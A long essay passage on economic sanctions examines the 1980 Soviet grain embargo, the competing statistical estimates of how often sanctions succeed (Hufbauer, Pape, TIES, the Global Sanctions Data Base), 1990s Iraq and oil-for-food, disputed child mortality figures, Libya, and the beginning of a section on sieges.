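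The political scientist Robert Paarlberg, in *Lessons of the Grain Embargo* (1980), blamed these other exporters for most of the failure. The Soviet Union imported about 31 million tonnes in the trade year that ended in June 1980. American forecasters had expected about 37 million without an embargo, so it replaced roughly two-thirds of the 17 million tonnes it had lost. The next year it imported more than before the embargo. It also used up stocks and bought more meat abroad. Soviet meat production fell by 1 or 2% in 1980, at least partly because of the poor harvests. Even a real meat shortage would have hurt shoppers, who had no say over the war.

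The cost to American farmers is more disputed. Grain prices dropped sharply in the first days, and the government promised to take over the cancelled contracts and support prices, at an expected cost of $2 billion to $3 billion. Prices recovered within weeks, and total American grain exports reached a record that year. Many farmers later blamed the embargo for the farm depression of the 1980s, but in a 1986 study the Department of Agriculture attributed it mainly to a strong dollar and weak world demand. The lasting loss was in the Soviet market, where the American share of grain imports fell from about three-quarters before the embargo to about a quarter in 1980–81.

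The grain embargo angered farmers enough to matter in an election, as Jefferson's embargo had angered New England's merchants. Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to end it, and lifted it on 24 April 1981 without any Soviet concession. Congress then made it harder to impose another by requiring the government to compensate farmers for embargoes aimed only at food, and by protecting existing export contracts. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, nearly eight years after grain sales resumed.

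## How often sanctions succeed: the statistical studies, 1985–2026

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often sanctions succeed, because many became famous by dragging on without result. Until the early 1980s scholars mostly studied such cases one at a time, and the common view was that sanctions never work. In 1982 Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, who had helped design sanctions at the US Treasury, began to collect every case they could find. With Kimberly Ann Elliott they published 103 cases in 1985 and about 115 in 1990. The third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases, from the blockade of Germany in 1914 to a threat against Ecuador in 2000.

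*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1985) found that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of cases. Malcolm Baldrige, Ronald Reagan's commerce secretary, reportedly carried the book's advice to cabinet meetings on an index card, and senators cited the 1990 edition when they debated whether to fight Iraq. Most researchers who have made later estimates either build on this count or attack it.

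### Scoring a case

Hufbauer and colleagues score each case from 1 to 4 on two measures. The first is the policy result, from failure (1) to a goal largely or entirely achieved (4). The second is what the sanctions contributed, scored 1 if they made things worse, 2 if they made little or no difference, 3 if they contributed substantially and 4 if they were decisive. The researchers multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success. Since 4 × 2 is only 8, a success needs at least a 3 on both measures.

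South Africa gets a 4 for the result, because apartheid ended, and a 3 for the contribution of sanctions, and the product of 12 counts as a success. A scorer who agreed with Levy that sanctions played a very small part would give the contribution a 2, and the case would become a failure with a score of 8. Haiti in the early 1990s also gets a 4 for the result, since General Raoul Cédras lost power. But the sanctions get a 1, because they drove desperate migrants towards the United States, so Haiti counts as a failure. The team based its scores largely on what earlier scholars wrote about each case, and admits that the scoring involves a good deal of judgment.

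A contribution score of 3 meant "modest" in 1990. In 2007 it meant "substantial" in one chapter but still "modest" in the concluding chapter. The threshold for success has not changed.

| Sender's goal | Success rate, 1990 edition | Success rate, 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 33% (17 of 51) | 51% (22 of 43) |
| Destabilising or changing a regime | 52% (11 of 21) | 31% (25 of 80) |
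| Stopping a minor military adventure | 33% (6 of 18) | 21% (4 of 19) |
| Weakening the target's military | 20% (2 of 10) | 31% (9 of 29) |
| Other major change of policy | 25% (5 of 20) | 30% (10 of 33) |
| All observations | 34% (41 of 120) | 34% (70 of 204) |

(There are more observations than cases because some cases had several targets or goals.)

The overall success rate stayed the same, but the ranking of goals changed. Attempts to bring down governments succeeded most often in the 1990 data, and modest demands did in the 2007 data. New cases explain only part of this change. The number of observations with modest goals fell from 51 to 43 while the dataset grew by 84, so the team must have moved some old cases to other categories. The team also widened the regime category to include attempts to promote democracy. The popular finding that modest demands succeed about half the time therefore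 depends on how the team sorted its cases in 2007.

Senders got at least part of what they wanted in 54% of the 204 observations, regardless of how much the sanctions contributed. In roughly 40 of the 204, the team credited the sender's success to something else, usually military force or events inside the target.

### Pape's recount

Pape went back through the 40 successes of the 1990 edition and kept five.

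He first removed 18 cases in which he thought force had decided the outcome. Six of these were military victories. Indian troops conquered Hyderabad in four days in 1948, and Biafra collapsed when 200,000 Nigerian soldiers overran its last strongholds. He credited the threat of superior force in seven more, including Rhodesia and Germany in 1918. One of the seven, the League of Nations' action against Greece in 1925, involved no economic sanctions, because the League's Council had rejected them in favour of a naval demonstration. He attributed the government's fall in the other five, including South Vietnam in 1963 and Chile under Salvador Allende, to US-sponsored coups.

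In eight of the remaining 22 cases, Pape found no meaningful concession. These include the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and American pressure on Egypt in 1963, after which Nasser briefly toned down his attacks on the United States and then resumed them more fiercely. The Iranian hostage case of 1979 looked to Pape like successful blackmail by Iran, because Washington had to freeze the Shah's assets and bar American claims against Iran to free its diplomats.

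Six of the remaining 14 were commercial disputes. Four of these were about compensation for foreign property that governments had seized, as Mexico did in 1938, one was about the price of Chilean copper, and one was about the volume of Soviet trade with Finland. In three other cases, Pape could not determine whether sanctions had worked. For example, when the Dutch gave up Indonesia in 1949, they were losing a guerrilla war and stood to lose American aid, and either might have been enough to make them leave.

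The five remaining successes were small. The Soviet Union released six British subjects accused of spying in 1933. South Korea dropped a plan to buy a nuclear reprocessing plant, Canada kept its embassy in Tel Aviv, El Salvador kept three murderers in prison, and Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China. Pape calls three of these issues trivial and doubts that the Soviet Union and El Salvador had wanted to do anything else.

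Five successes in 115 cases is just over 4%. Pape also removed cases that he thought did not belong among the failures, which left 85 cases and a success rate of 6%, or 9% if the undecided cases count as successes.

His conclusion about Suez is hard to accept. He credits the Soviet threat of nuclear attack, citing evidence that the prime minister, Anthony Eden, feared a general war. But that fear explains the ceasefire better than the later decision to withdraw.

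### Where the gap comes from

Most of the gap between 34% and 4% comes from definitions. Of the 35 successes Pape rejected, 18 depend on whether sanctions get the credit when force is also used, six on whether a dispute over property or prices counts as a sanctions case, and three on how to classify doubtful cases. Pape rejected the other eight because he saw no concession, but four of those depend on how large a concession has to be. The two sides disagree about what happened or why only in the remaining four and in a few of the force cases, such as Greece and Suez. Restoring the 18 force cases alone would raise Pape's rate from 4% to 20%.

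Elliott replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998) that her team had asked whether sanctions contribute to a result, often alongside other measures, while Pape was asking whether they can replace force. The 2007 edition keeps that position and describes sanctions as often a necessary prelude to stronger measures. Baldwin went further, saying that sanctions should "be defined in terms of means rather than ends" (quoted in Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, 2003), because governments choose among tools and use each for many purposes. On this view, a success rate means little until it is compared with the success rates and costs of the alternatives. Sanctions that work one time in ten may still be the best choice if diplomacy would fail and war would cost a hundred times as much.

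This argument is much better than Baldwin's earlier one that harming a target is already a partial success. But it concerns whether a government should use sanctions, and the answer to that still depends on how often they work.

Hufbauer's team overcounts successful coercion by including the six conquests and five coups, in which the governments never chose to yield. Pape is too strict in excluding the seven cases of military threat, since a government can yield to two pressures when either alone would have failed. Adding all seven and the three undecided cases to his five successes gives 15 of 115, or 13%. On the 1990 data, the success rate in political disputes is probably between 4% and 13%, unless the threshold for a concession is very low.

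### Threats that worked

All of these rates omit most cases in which the target gave in when threatened. Drezner points out that settling at that stage is also better for the sender, because both sides lose trade once sanctions begin. If each side knew exactly how much the other could bear, and they could divide the disputed issue in any proportion, every threat would work and no government would impose sanctions.

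Governments do impose sanctions, so theorists relax one of those assumptions. In a 1996 model by the political scientist Alastair Smith, the sender does not know whether the target would rather yield or suffer. Targets that would rather yield usually do so when threatened or soon after, so the sanctions that last are mostly against targets that will never yield. In Drezner's own model, the two sides know each other well but expect more disputes, and each fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one. The models give different reasons why bargaining fails, but all predict more concessions when sanctions are threatened than after they are imposed.

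A hypothetical example shows how much this selection effect could matter. Suppose senders threaten sanctions in 100 disputes. The target gives way in 40. The sender drops the matter in 20 and imposes sanctions in the other 40, of which 10 succeed. The success rate is 25% for imposed sanctions but 50% across all 100 disputes.

In their 1990 data, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott recorded only five cases that ended before the threatened sanctions were imposed, and they scored four of these as complete successes. Two of the five cases, over South Korea's reprocessing plant and El Salvador's prisoners, are also among the five successes that Pape accepted.

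Five cases are too few to test a theory. Governments also have good reason to hide successful threats, since the target does not want to look weak and the sender may not want to embarrass an ally. Drezner therefore turned to American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where the threats are public. Many of these disputes ended before any sanctions began, and they produced significantly larger concessions than those in which sanctions were imposed.

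Pape would exclude these disputes. Drezner answers that they have the same structure as the political ones, and that at least six statistical studies had found that military power did not significantly help in winning concessions. He adds that most of the demands in the older data were modest, although by Pape's tabulation only 51 of the 120 were. The objection still has some force, because a government can't give up a province as quietly as it can change a fishing regulation. Drezner's results make it very likely that selection effects exist, but they don't show how large those effects are in disputes over security.

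### The TIES data

To count threats properly, researchers had to build a new dataset, TIES. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its second version. The team searched newspapers and news archives for words such as "embargo" and "asset freeze", wrote a summary of each likely case and coded the summaries. To count as a threat, a statement only has to raise the possibility of sanctions and identify the behaviour the sender objects to. The case is closed if nobody mentions the threat again for a year.

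The collection has 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 and only threatened them in 567. Almost half the cases, 672, are purely trade disputes, which Morgan and colleagues included so that users could decide whether to drop them.

The TIES team records whether the target gave way completely or partly, the two sides negotiated a settlement, the sender gave up, or the dispute ended in stalemate. A strict count of successes includes only cases in which the target gave way. A loose count adds settlements, in which the target may have conceded a lot or very little.

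The two ways of counting explain a puzzle in the rates that scholars usually quote. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Sanctions*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Economics*, report that imposed sanctions work in about a quarter of cases, and that targets change their policies in over half of cases once threats are included. (They also attribute the quarter to the 1990 edition of Hufbauer's book. That edition's overall rate was 34%, and 24% was its rate for sanctions after 1973.)

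These figures almost certainly come from different codings. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used 842 cases from the first version of TIES, of which 510 reached imposition and 332 ended at the threat. If a quarter of the 510 succeeded, there were about 128 successes. For more than half of all 842 cases to succeed, at least 294 of the 332 threats, almost nine in ten, would also have to succeed. That isn't believable, because senders often dropped their threats. The rise from a quarter to over a half must therefore come partly from including threats and partly from counting settlements as successes.

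Senders threatened sanctions in 664 of the 842 cases and went on to impose them in 332 of those. A threat alone therefore succeeded in at most half of the cases in which one was made, however success is coded.

Felbermayr and colleagues think threats also explain why governments keep using a tool that usually fails. If a government never imposed sanctions, others would soon stop believing its threats, so a failed sanction may still be worthwhile because it makes the next threat work. They add that many governments may avoid testing a nuclear weapon or invading a neighbour because they expect sanctions, even when nobody has threatened them. Both ideas are plausible, but the second is close to untestable because researchers cannot identify the tests and invasions that governments decided against.

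### The Global Sanctions Data Base

The largest collection is now the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It classifies cases by the senders' announced objectives, and many cases have more than one.

| Announced objective | Cases |
|---|---|
| Defend human rights | 455 |
| Promote democracy | 400 |
| Change a specific policy | 305 |
| End a war | 283 |
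| Stop terrorism | 159 |
| Prevent a war | 154 |
| Destabilise a regime | 95 |
| End a territorial conflict | 79 |
| Other | 217 |

About 40% of the human rights cases ended in full or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, and about 40% are still in force. Iacoviello gives the success rate as 40%, but excluding the unfinished cases raises it to about two-thirds. Sanctions to prevent a war succeeded more often than sanctions to end one. Among sanctions with objectives unrelated to security, those meant to change a specific policy failed most often. Sanctions meant to destabilise a regime usually failed.

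Those last two objectives have also become much rarer. Senders aimed to change a specific policy in over 60% of cases in the 1950s and in under 10% by the 2020s, while attempts at destabilisation fell from over 20% to almost none. The overall success rate could therefore rise just because senders now pursue different objectives, even if sanctions are no more effective. Iacoviello reports that the share of successful sanctions peaked in 2016. Later years are hard to judge because 95% of the sanctions that began in the 2020s are still in place.

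More seriously, the compilers take both the objectives and the outcomes mainly from senders' own statements. A government that wants to lift an unpopular sanction has an incentive to declare success first. Felbermayr and colleagues warn against trusting such declarations after many years, when the sender's aims may have changed. Unlike Hufbauer's team, the compilers also don't separately score how much the sanctions contributed. Their successes are therefore more comparable to the 54% of cases in which the sender got what it wanted than to the 34% in which sanctions helped.

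### Which predictors hold up

Scholars have proposed many conditions for success, but their results often contradict each other. In *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, Drury (1998) reanalysed the data behind Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's advice to governments and found that most of the relationships were not statistically significant. Bapat and colleagues later tested 18 proposed predictors on the TIES data. Because results in this field often depend on which other variables a researcher includes, they ran a regression for every possible combination of the 18 (262,143 in all) and looked for effects that held whichever other variables were included.

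Two survived at every stage, for threats as well as imposed sanctions: severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution.

The evidence on cost is the strongest. In the 2007 edition of Hufbauer's study, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national product and failures cost 1.6%, excluding Iraq, where the losses were extreme. In the team's main regression, each additional 1% of national product lost raised the odds of success by about 20%. Pape found no significant relationship in his recoded data, but with only five clear successes among 85 cases, he had little chance of finding one. There is better reason to be cautious about TIES, where coders judge whether the damage was "major" or "severe". They may be more likely to call a target's losses severe if they know that it gave way.

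The result for international organisations is less secure because it depends on the data. In the Hufbauer data, one supported the sanctions in 21% of successes and 22% of failures. But Drury found that cooperation among senders reduces the chance of success only when no such organisation is involved, and Bapat and colleagues found that the number of senders alone had no consistent effect. Perhaps an organisation helps by keeping a coalition together, while a loose group of allies drifts apart or agrees only on weak measures.

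In the Hufbauer data, a modest goal predicts about four times the odds of success, but only on the combined score. When the team predicted the policy result alone, the effect almost vanished. Senders with ambitious goals seem to achieve them about as often, probably because they are more willing to use force, and sanctions then receive less of the credit. In TIES, demands on less important issues also tend to succeed more often, though the result is significant in only about half the regressions.

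Sanctions have succeeded more often against friendly targets, but the link is weaker after controlling for other factors. They succeeded in 46% of the Hufbauer cases where relations had been cordial and 19% where relations had been hostile, though the effect was only just significant in the main regression. Bapat and colleagues found no systematic effect of a formal alliance. Earlier studies disagreed on whether sanctions against allies work better, worse or no differently.

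No proper test has shown that sanctions work better when imposed quickly. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4, and Hufbauer's team advises governments to impose them at full strength from the start: "Slam the hammer, don't turn the screw". But sanctions normally end when they succeed, so successes would look shorter even if speed made no difference. The team acknowledges that long cases also give black knights time to appear. Duration was not among the 18 predictors. A 2025 study by Bayer and colleagues, cited by Iacoviello, found that financial sanctions did better when they came before trade sanctions, which suggests that order may matter.

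Bapat and colleagues found no consistent effect from several other factors often thought to matter: "smart" sanctions aimed at leaders and their supporters, instability in the target, and the sender's willingness to bear costs. Democracies were easier targets in the Hufbauer data but, if anything, harder ones in TIES. Hufbauer and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a given sanction will work.

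The main success rates, with the cases they cover and the definitions behind them, are as follows.

| Source | Cases counted | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, 1990 | 120 observations, 1914–1990 | Goal at least partly met, with a real contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 2007 | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | The same | 34% |
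| The same, result only | The same | Goal at least partly met, whatever the cause | 54% |
| Pape, all cases | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Significant concession with no better explanation | 4% |
| Pape, valid cases only | 85 cases | The same | 6%, or 9% with undecided cases |
| TIES, imposed sanctions | 845 cases, 1945–2005 | Target gives way, probably without settlements | About 25% |
| TIES, threats and imposed sanctions | 888 cases, 1971–2000 | Target changes policy, probably with settlements | Over 50% |
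| Global Sanctions Data Base, human rights | 455 cases, 1950–2023 | Full or partial success, mainly by the sender's account | About 40% |
| The same, finished cases only | About 270 cases | The same | About 67% |

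## Iraq in the 1990s and why economic pain seldom brings concessions

Iraq lost about half its economy and conceded very little, although in the statistical studies targets that lose more concede more often. Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council banned all trade with Iraq except in medicine and, in some circumstances, food. Turkey and Saudi Arabia closed the pipelines that carried most of Iraq's oil, which had earned nearly all the country's foreign currency. Drezner reports in *How not to sanction* that these were thought to be the most punishing sanctions in history. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, still did not give up any of Kuwait until an American-led army drove his troops out in February 1991.

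Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in November 1990 that avoiding a war would be worth the delay if sanctions took 12 to 18 months to work instead of six. Nobody can know whether another year would have got Iraq out of Kuwait, but the sanctions lasted until 2003, and those years give little support to Crowe's hopes.

After the war the Council kept the embargo and set new terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection, accept its border with Kuwait, return stolen property and pay compensation. Drezner quotes an estimate that sanctions cost Iraq $175 billion to $250 billion in oil revenue, and says a family's monthly food cost over 250 times as much after five years. But Iraq had become much poorer before the sanctions. According to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*,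 income per head fell by 57% between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran. Bombing in 1991 also wrecked power stations and water works.

Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, so the government began rationing almost at once. Households collected flour, rice, sugar and cooking oil from local shops for very little money. The rations kept people alive and made most families dependent on the government the sanctions were supposed to weaken.

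### Oil-for-food

In 1991 the UN Security Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food. Saddam Hussein refused, and exports began under a revised scheme only in December 1996. Buyers paid into an account controlled by the UN, which released the money for approved purchases. The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, later investigated the scheme. Its report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), found that Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil and received $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. Much of the rest went on compensation for the Gulf War.

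Suppliers funded the kickbacks by inflating their prices. A wheat supplier, for example, would agree to overcharge Iraq by about 10%. The UN account paid the inflated price, and the supplier passed the extra back to Baghdad as a fee for "after-sales service" or inland transport. Iraq collected $1.55 billion in these fees on contracts with 2,253 companies, and another $229 million in surcharges on oil.

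Iraq could also choose its customers. According to CBS News, it turned away American, British and Japanese oil buyers and favoured companies from France, Russia and China, three permanent members of the Security Council that seemed more willing to lift the sanctions. Smuggling, which the Council on Foreign Relations puts at $10.9 billion, was worth far more than the kickbacks. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) criticises UN members for tolerating smuggling on a large scale, but also credits the programme with maintaining minimum standards of nutrition and health.

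### The weapons that Iraq no longer had

American investigators searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and secretly destroyed most of the chemical and biological weapons it had not declared to UN inspectors. Sanctions then kept Hussein short of the money and parts he needed to restart his weapons programmes. The sanctions worked as containment, which is closer to a strategic embargo than to coercion, and they worked better than almost anyone realised at the time.

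Drezner goes a little too far when he classes the case as a catastrophic failure on the grounds that Iraq made no observable concessions. He also quotes George Lopez and David Cortright, who credit sanctions with making Iraq accept inspections and settle its border dispute with Kuwait. Iraq recognised the border in November 1994, but American troops had rushed to Kuwait the month before, so Pape would not credit the sanctions. The larger failure was that Iraq had given up its banned weapons but would not prove it. The American and British governments believed that sanctions were failing, which helped lead them to war.

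### The child mortality figures

*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) traces the claim that sanctions killed half a million Iraqi children to two surveys and shows that neither supports it. Most people who remember the sanctions believe the claim.

In 1995 a small UN survey in Baghdad, with interviewers supplied by the government, suggested that deaths before the age of five had risen from 33 per 1,000 births to about 245. Two researchers extrapolated this to 567,000 deaths. When teams with outside interviewers went back to the same women in 1996 and 1997, they could not confirm many of the deaths, and some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths. Few people noticed the correction. In 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, about half a million dead children, and Albright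 replied that "we think the price is worth it". (Albright later called the answer a terrible mistake.)

The second survey looked much better, although the government had again supplied the field staff. In 1999 Unicef covered 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq, trained the interviewers carefully and had independent experts check the data. The death rate appeared to have risen from 56 per 1,000 in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s.

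After the invasion, three large surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, asked Iraqi women for full birth histories. The organisers of the first thought its death rates were implausibly low and sent interviewers back to every household, but the rates were still low. All three surveys put child mortality in 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Hussein's government rigged the 1999 data, during either fieldwork or data entry, to get the sanctions lifted. The UN quietly revised its own estimates in 2009, but in 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, still used the old figure to argue that the invasion had saved many children's lives.

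The sanctions may still have killed some children. Child mortality in neighbouring countries kept falling while Iraq made little progress. Blair's figures imply about 700,000 births a year, so if mortality would otherwise have been 10 per 1,000 lower, about 7,000 more children died each year. Nobody knows how much of any such gap the sanctions caused. Dyson and Cetorelli think the sanctions were a very small part of the harm that Hussein's rule did to Iraq.

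### Estimates of deaths worldwide

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to count deaths from sanctions worldwide. It uses death rates from 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, and compares each country's sanctioned years with its other years after adjusting for global trends and for differences in income, schooling, democracy and war. It also gives more weight to unsanctioned cases that resemble the sanctioned ones.

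Sanctions raised deaths among children under five by about 9% and among people aged 60 to 80 by about 2%. The effect on infants grew the longer economic sanctions lasted, and there was no significant difference before they began, which is some evidence that the deaths followed the sanctions. American sanctions accounted for most of the effect. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN caused 564,258 deaths a year in 2012–21 (95% confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000). That is close to some estimates of all deaths from war.

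The estimated death toll is much less certain than the finding that sanctions increase deaths. By the study's figures, the toll equals 3.6% of deaths in the sanctioned countries, which implies that nearly 16 million people die there each year, more than a quarter of the world's total. The sanctioned countries must therefore include some very populous ones, and the method applies the same average percentage to all of them, although a few limited measures against a large economy surely do less harm than a near-total embargo on a small one.

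Governments also tend to impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble. To deal with this, Rodríguez and colleagues used a country's distance from the United States and Europe in UN votes to predict sanctions, on the assumption that the votes themselves don't affect health. With that method, sanctions imposed without the UN had a significant effect only on newborns and infants. The assumption is debatable, since governments hostile to Washington may run their economies differently in other ways. Rodríguez and colleagues controlled for trade and economic policy to try to allow for this. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* had raised a related objection to an earlier study by Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs, which attributed more than 40,000 deaths in Venezuela to sanctions. Controlling for income, however, may lead to an underestimate, because it hides deaths that sanctions cause by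 making people poorer.

Rodríguez and colleagues, however, found no significant effect for UN sanctions, though they warn that a large one remains possible. In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, Majdzadeh (2026) cites an earlier study that found UN sanctions shortened lives by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average. But he or she notes that Iran's life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed. Because Iranians had trouble getting and affording medicine, Majdzadeh suggests that families and the health system absorbed much of the harm before it showed up in deaths.

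### Passing on the loss

Iraqis suffered a great deal even if the worst figures were false, but Hussein could decide who suffered most. His government chose who could import scarce goods and sell them at higher prices, so the embargo enriched its supporters while teachers sold their furniture. The political scientist Dursun Peksen argues in *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (CNAS, 2019) that autocrats often survive sanctions because they need to keep only a small group of supporters content.

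Sanctions do raise a leader's risk of losing office, by about 28% according to Nikolay Marinov's *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (2005). The paper followed national leaders year by year through the second half of the twentieth century and compared each country with itself over time. If the risk is normally 10% a year, it becomes 12.8% under sanctions, and the chance of lasting ten years drops from 35% to 25%. That is a real danger, but most leaders would accept it before giving up something they thought essential to their survival. Marinov's method also can't fully rule out that senders choose to impose sanctions when a leader is already in difficulty.

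Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010) that sanctions threaten personal dictators more than ruling parties or juntas, which are better at raising taxes and moving money around. Hussein's rule was about as personal as any dictator's, yet he stayed in power through more than twelve years of sanctions. Smuggled oil probably explains much of this.

Governments responded to Iraq's suffering with targeted or "smart" sanctions, which aim at the rulers. They freeze the assets of named people and companies, deny visas, and ban sales of arms or luxury goods. The Security Council has not imposed a total embargo since the one on Haiti in 1994. Targeted sanctions have not brought more concessions. Peksen puts the success rate of most of them at about 20%, compared with 40% for ordinary trade and financial sanctions. Thomas Biersteker and colleagues, in *Targeted Sanctions*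 (2016), judged that targeted UN sanctions changed the target's behaviour in only about 10% of episodes, though they limited what the target could do in more than a quarter. These comparisons are a little unfair, because governments may choose mild measures when they don't care much about the result.

Targeted sanctions also do not always do the most harm to their targets. Iacoviello describes research by Keerati (2022) on the American sanctions of 2014 against certain Russian companies. The sanctioned companies could no longer borrow abroad, credit became scarce inside Russia, and companies that were not under sanctions shrank more than those that were.

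### Repression and public opinion

A government that cannot buy off discontent can suppress it instead. Peksen tested this in *Better or Worse?* (2009) with yearly data for 1981–2000 on disappearances, political killings, torture and political imprisonment. Governments under sanctions committed more of these abuses, after allowing for other causes of repression. Broad sanctions worsened the abuses more than limited ones did, and sanctions by several countries worsened them more than sanctions by one.

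The evidence that financial sanctions increase repression is not quite as unambiguous as Drezner says. Senders often impose sanctions on a government because it represses people, so repression may be a cause of the sanctions rather than a result. In *Precision-Guided or Blunt?* (2020), Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier modelled how the United States chooses its targets and did not find that American sanctions worsened basic human rights.

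Public opinion is just as hard to predict. Galtung expected sanctions to unite a country, and Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit found something similar in Israel, where the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods from West Bank settlements increased support for hardline policies. But in survey experiments published in 2019, Timothy Frye found that sanctions over Crimea did not rally Russians behind their government. Reminding people of the sanctions made some groups less supportive of the government, and made people like the countries that imposed them less. The annexation of Crimea itself affected their views more than the sanctions did.

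Even a public that blames its ruler needs some way to force a change. Iraqis in the south and north rose against Hussein in March 1991, when his army was beaten and the country was in ruins. He crushed the southern revolt, and only the Kurds in the north, protected by Western air cover, escaped his control.

### What yielding would have gained

Hussein also had reasons to refuse that were unrelated to who bore the losses. He wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to think he might still have chemical weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had feared Iran more than the consequences of keeping the inspectors out. Proving that Iraq had disarmed would have ended the bluff, and losing more oil revenue did not make that less dangerous. He gave this explanation as a prisoner with a reputation to protect, but it fits his decision to destroy the weapons while leaving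 others unsure whether he still had them.

Like the rivals in Drezner's model, Hussein also had good reason to expect that one concession would lead to another demand. Iraq already faced a long list of demands from countries that had just fought it and were still flying warplanes over its territory.

Above all, Hussein had little reason to expect relief. Under the Council's April 1991 resolution, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once Iraq had met the weapons terms. But the next month President George H. W. Bush said he did not want the sanctions lifted while Hussein was in power. In 1997 Albright, by then secretary of state, rejected the view that disarmament alone should end them, and in 1998 Congress made removing Hussein official policy. The United States could veto any decision to lift the embargo, so p in the inequality used earlier was close to zero.

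That does not excuse all of Iraq's conduct. Iraq gave the UN a false account of its weapons in April 1991, before Bush had said anything like this. Hussein may have guessed what Washington wanted, but when he began cheating, the terms still offered him a way to get the sanctions lifted.

### Libya

Sanctions on Libya were far milder than those on Iraq and achieved much more. The United States and Britain blamed Libyan agents for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. In 1992 the Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya. The next year it froze some Libyan assets and banned some oil equipment, but it never stopped Libya from selling oil. In April 1999 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, handed over two suspects, and the Council suspended its sanctions at once.

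In 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie bombing and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim. It would pay $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions for good, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when Washington took Libya off its list of states that sponsor terrorism. Each side could therefore hold something back until the other had acted. That December Gaddafi also gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year.

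American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with Gaddafi's decision to give up his weapons programmes, and pointed out that he announced it less than a week after American soldiers captured Hussein. But Libya had approached British intelligence about its weapons in March 2003, just before the invasion began. Martin Indyk, who had taken part in secret talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, wrote that the Libyans had offered to give up their chemical weapons as early as 1999, but the administration had chosen to settle Lockerbie first. In October 2003 American and British officials had also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the nuclear programme harder to hide.

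Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), give most weight to how the American and British governments bargained. They kept their demands limited, stopped trying to overthrow Gaddafi and answered each concession with one of their own. This seems to explain the surrender of the Lockerbie suspects, which came four years before the Iraq war. But the two governments had also agreed to hold the trial in the Netherlands, and African governments had begun to ignore the flight ban. Gaddafi's later decision to give up his weapons programs has too many possible causes to be credited mainly to sanctions. He also gave up fairly little, because Libya had bought a lot of nuclear equipment without getting it to work.

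Libya's first concession led to further demands, as the theory predicts, and Gaddafi kept conceding because each step brought him something. In 2011 he faced an uprising, and NATO aircraft, including American and British ones, attacked his forces until rebels caught and killed him. In March of that year, North Korea's foreign ministry said the weapons deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it.

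## Sieges and food blockades since 1992

Under the embargo, Iraq's government could still import some food and hand it out as rations. An army that surrounds a town can stop nearly everything, so sieges should be a good way to test whether a tighter cutoff coerces better than sanctions. The main cases since 1992 are Sarajevo, Gaza, El Fasher in Sudan and the besieged towns of Syria. In all of them the besiegers also shelled or bombed the people inside, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of hunger.

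### Sarajevo

Bosnian Serb forces surrounded Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital, in April 1992. Their leaders wanted a separate Serb state and a divided capital, and the Muslim-led government in the city refused both. The city held out for more than three and a half years, although the besiegers had far more heavy weapons and many observers had expected a quick surrender.

UN peacekeepers ran Sarajevo's airport, and relief flights brought in about 160,000 tonnes of supplies, roughly a fourteenth of what the Western powers delivered in the Berlin airlift. From 1993 Bosnians also used an 800-metre tunnel under the runway. *Blue Helmets and Black Markets*, by the political scientist Peter Andreas, describes thousands of people and tons of food and weapons passing through the tunnel every day while the UN pretended it did not exist.

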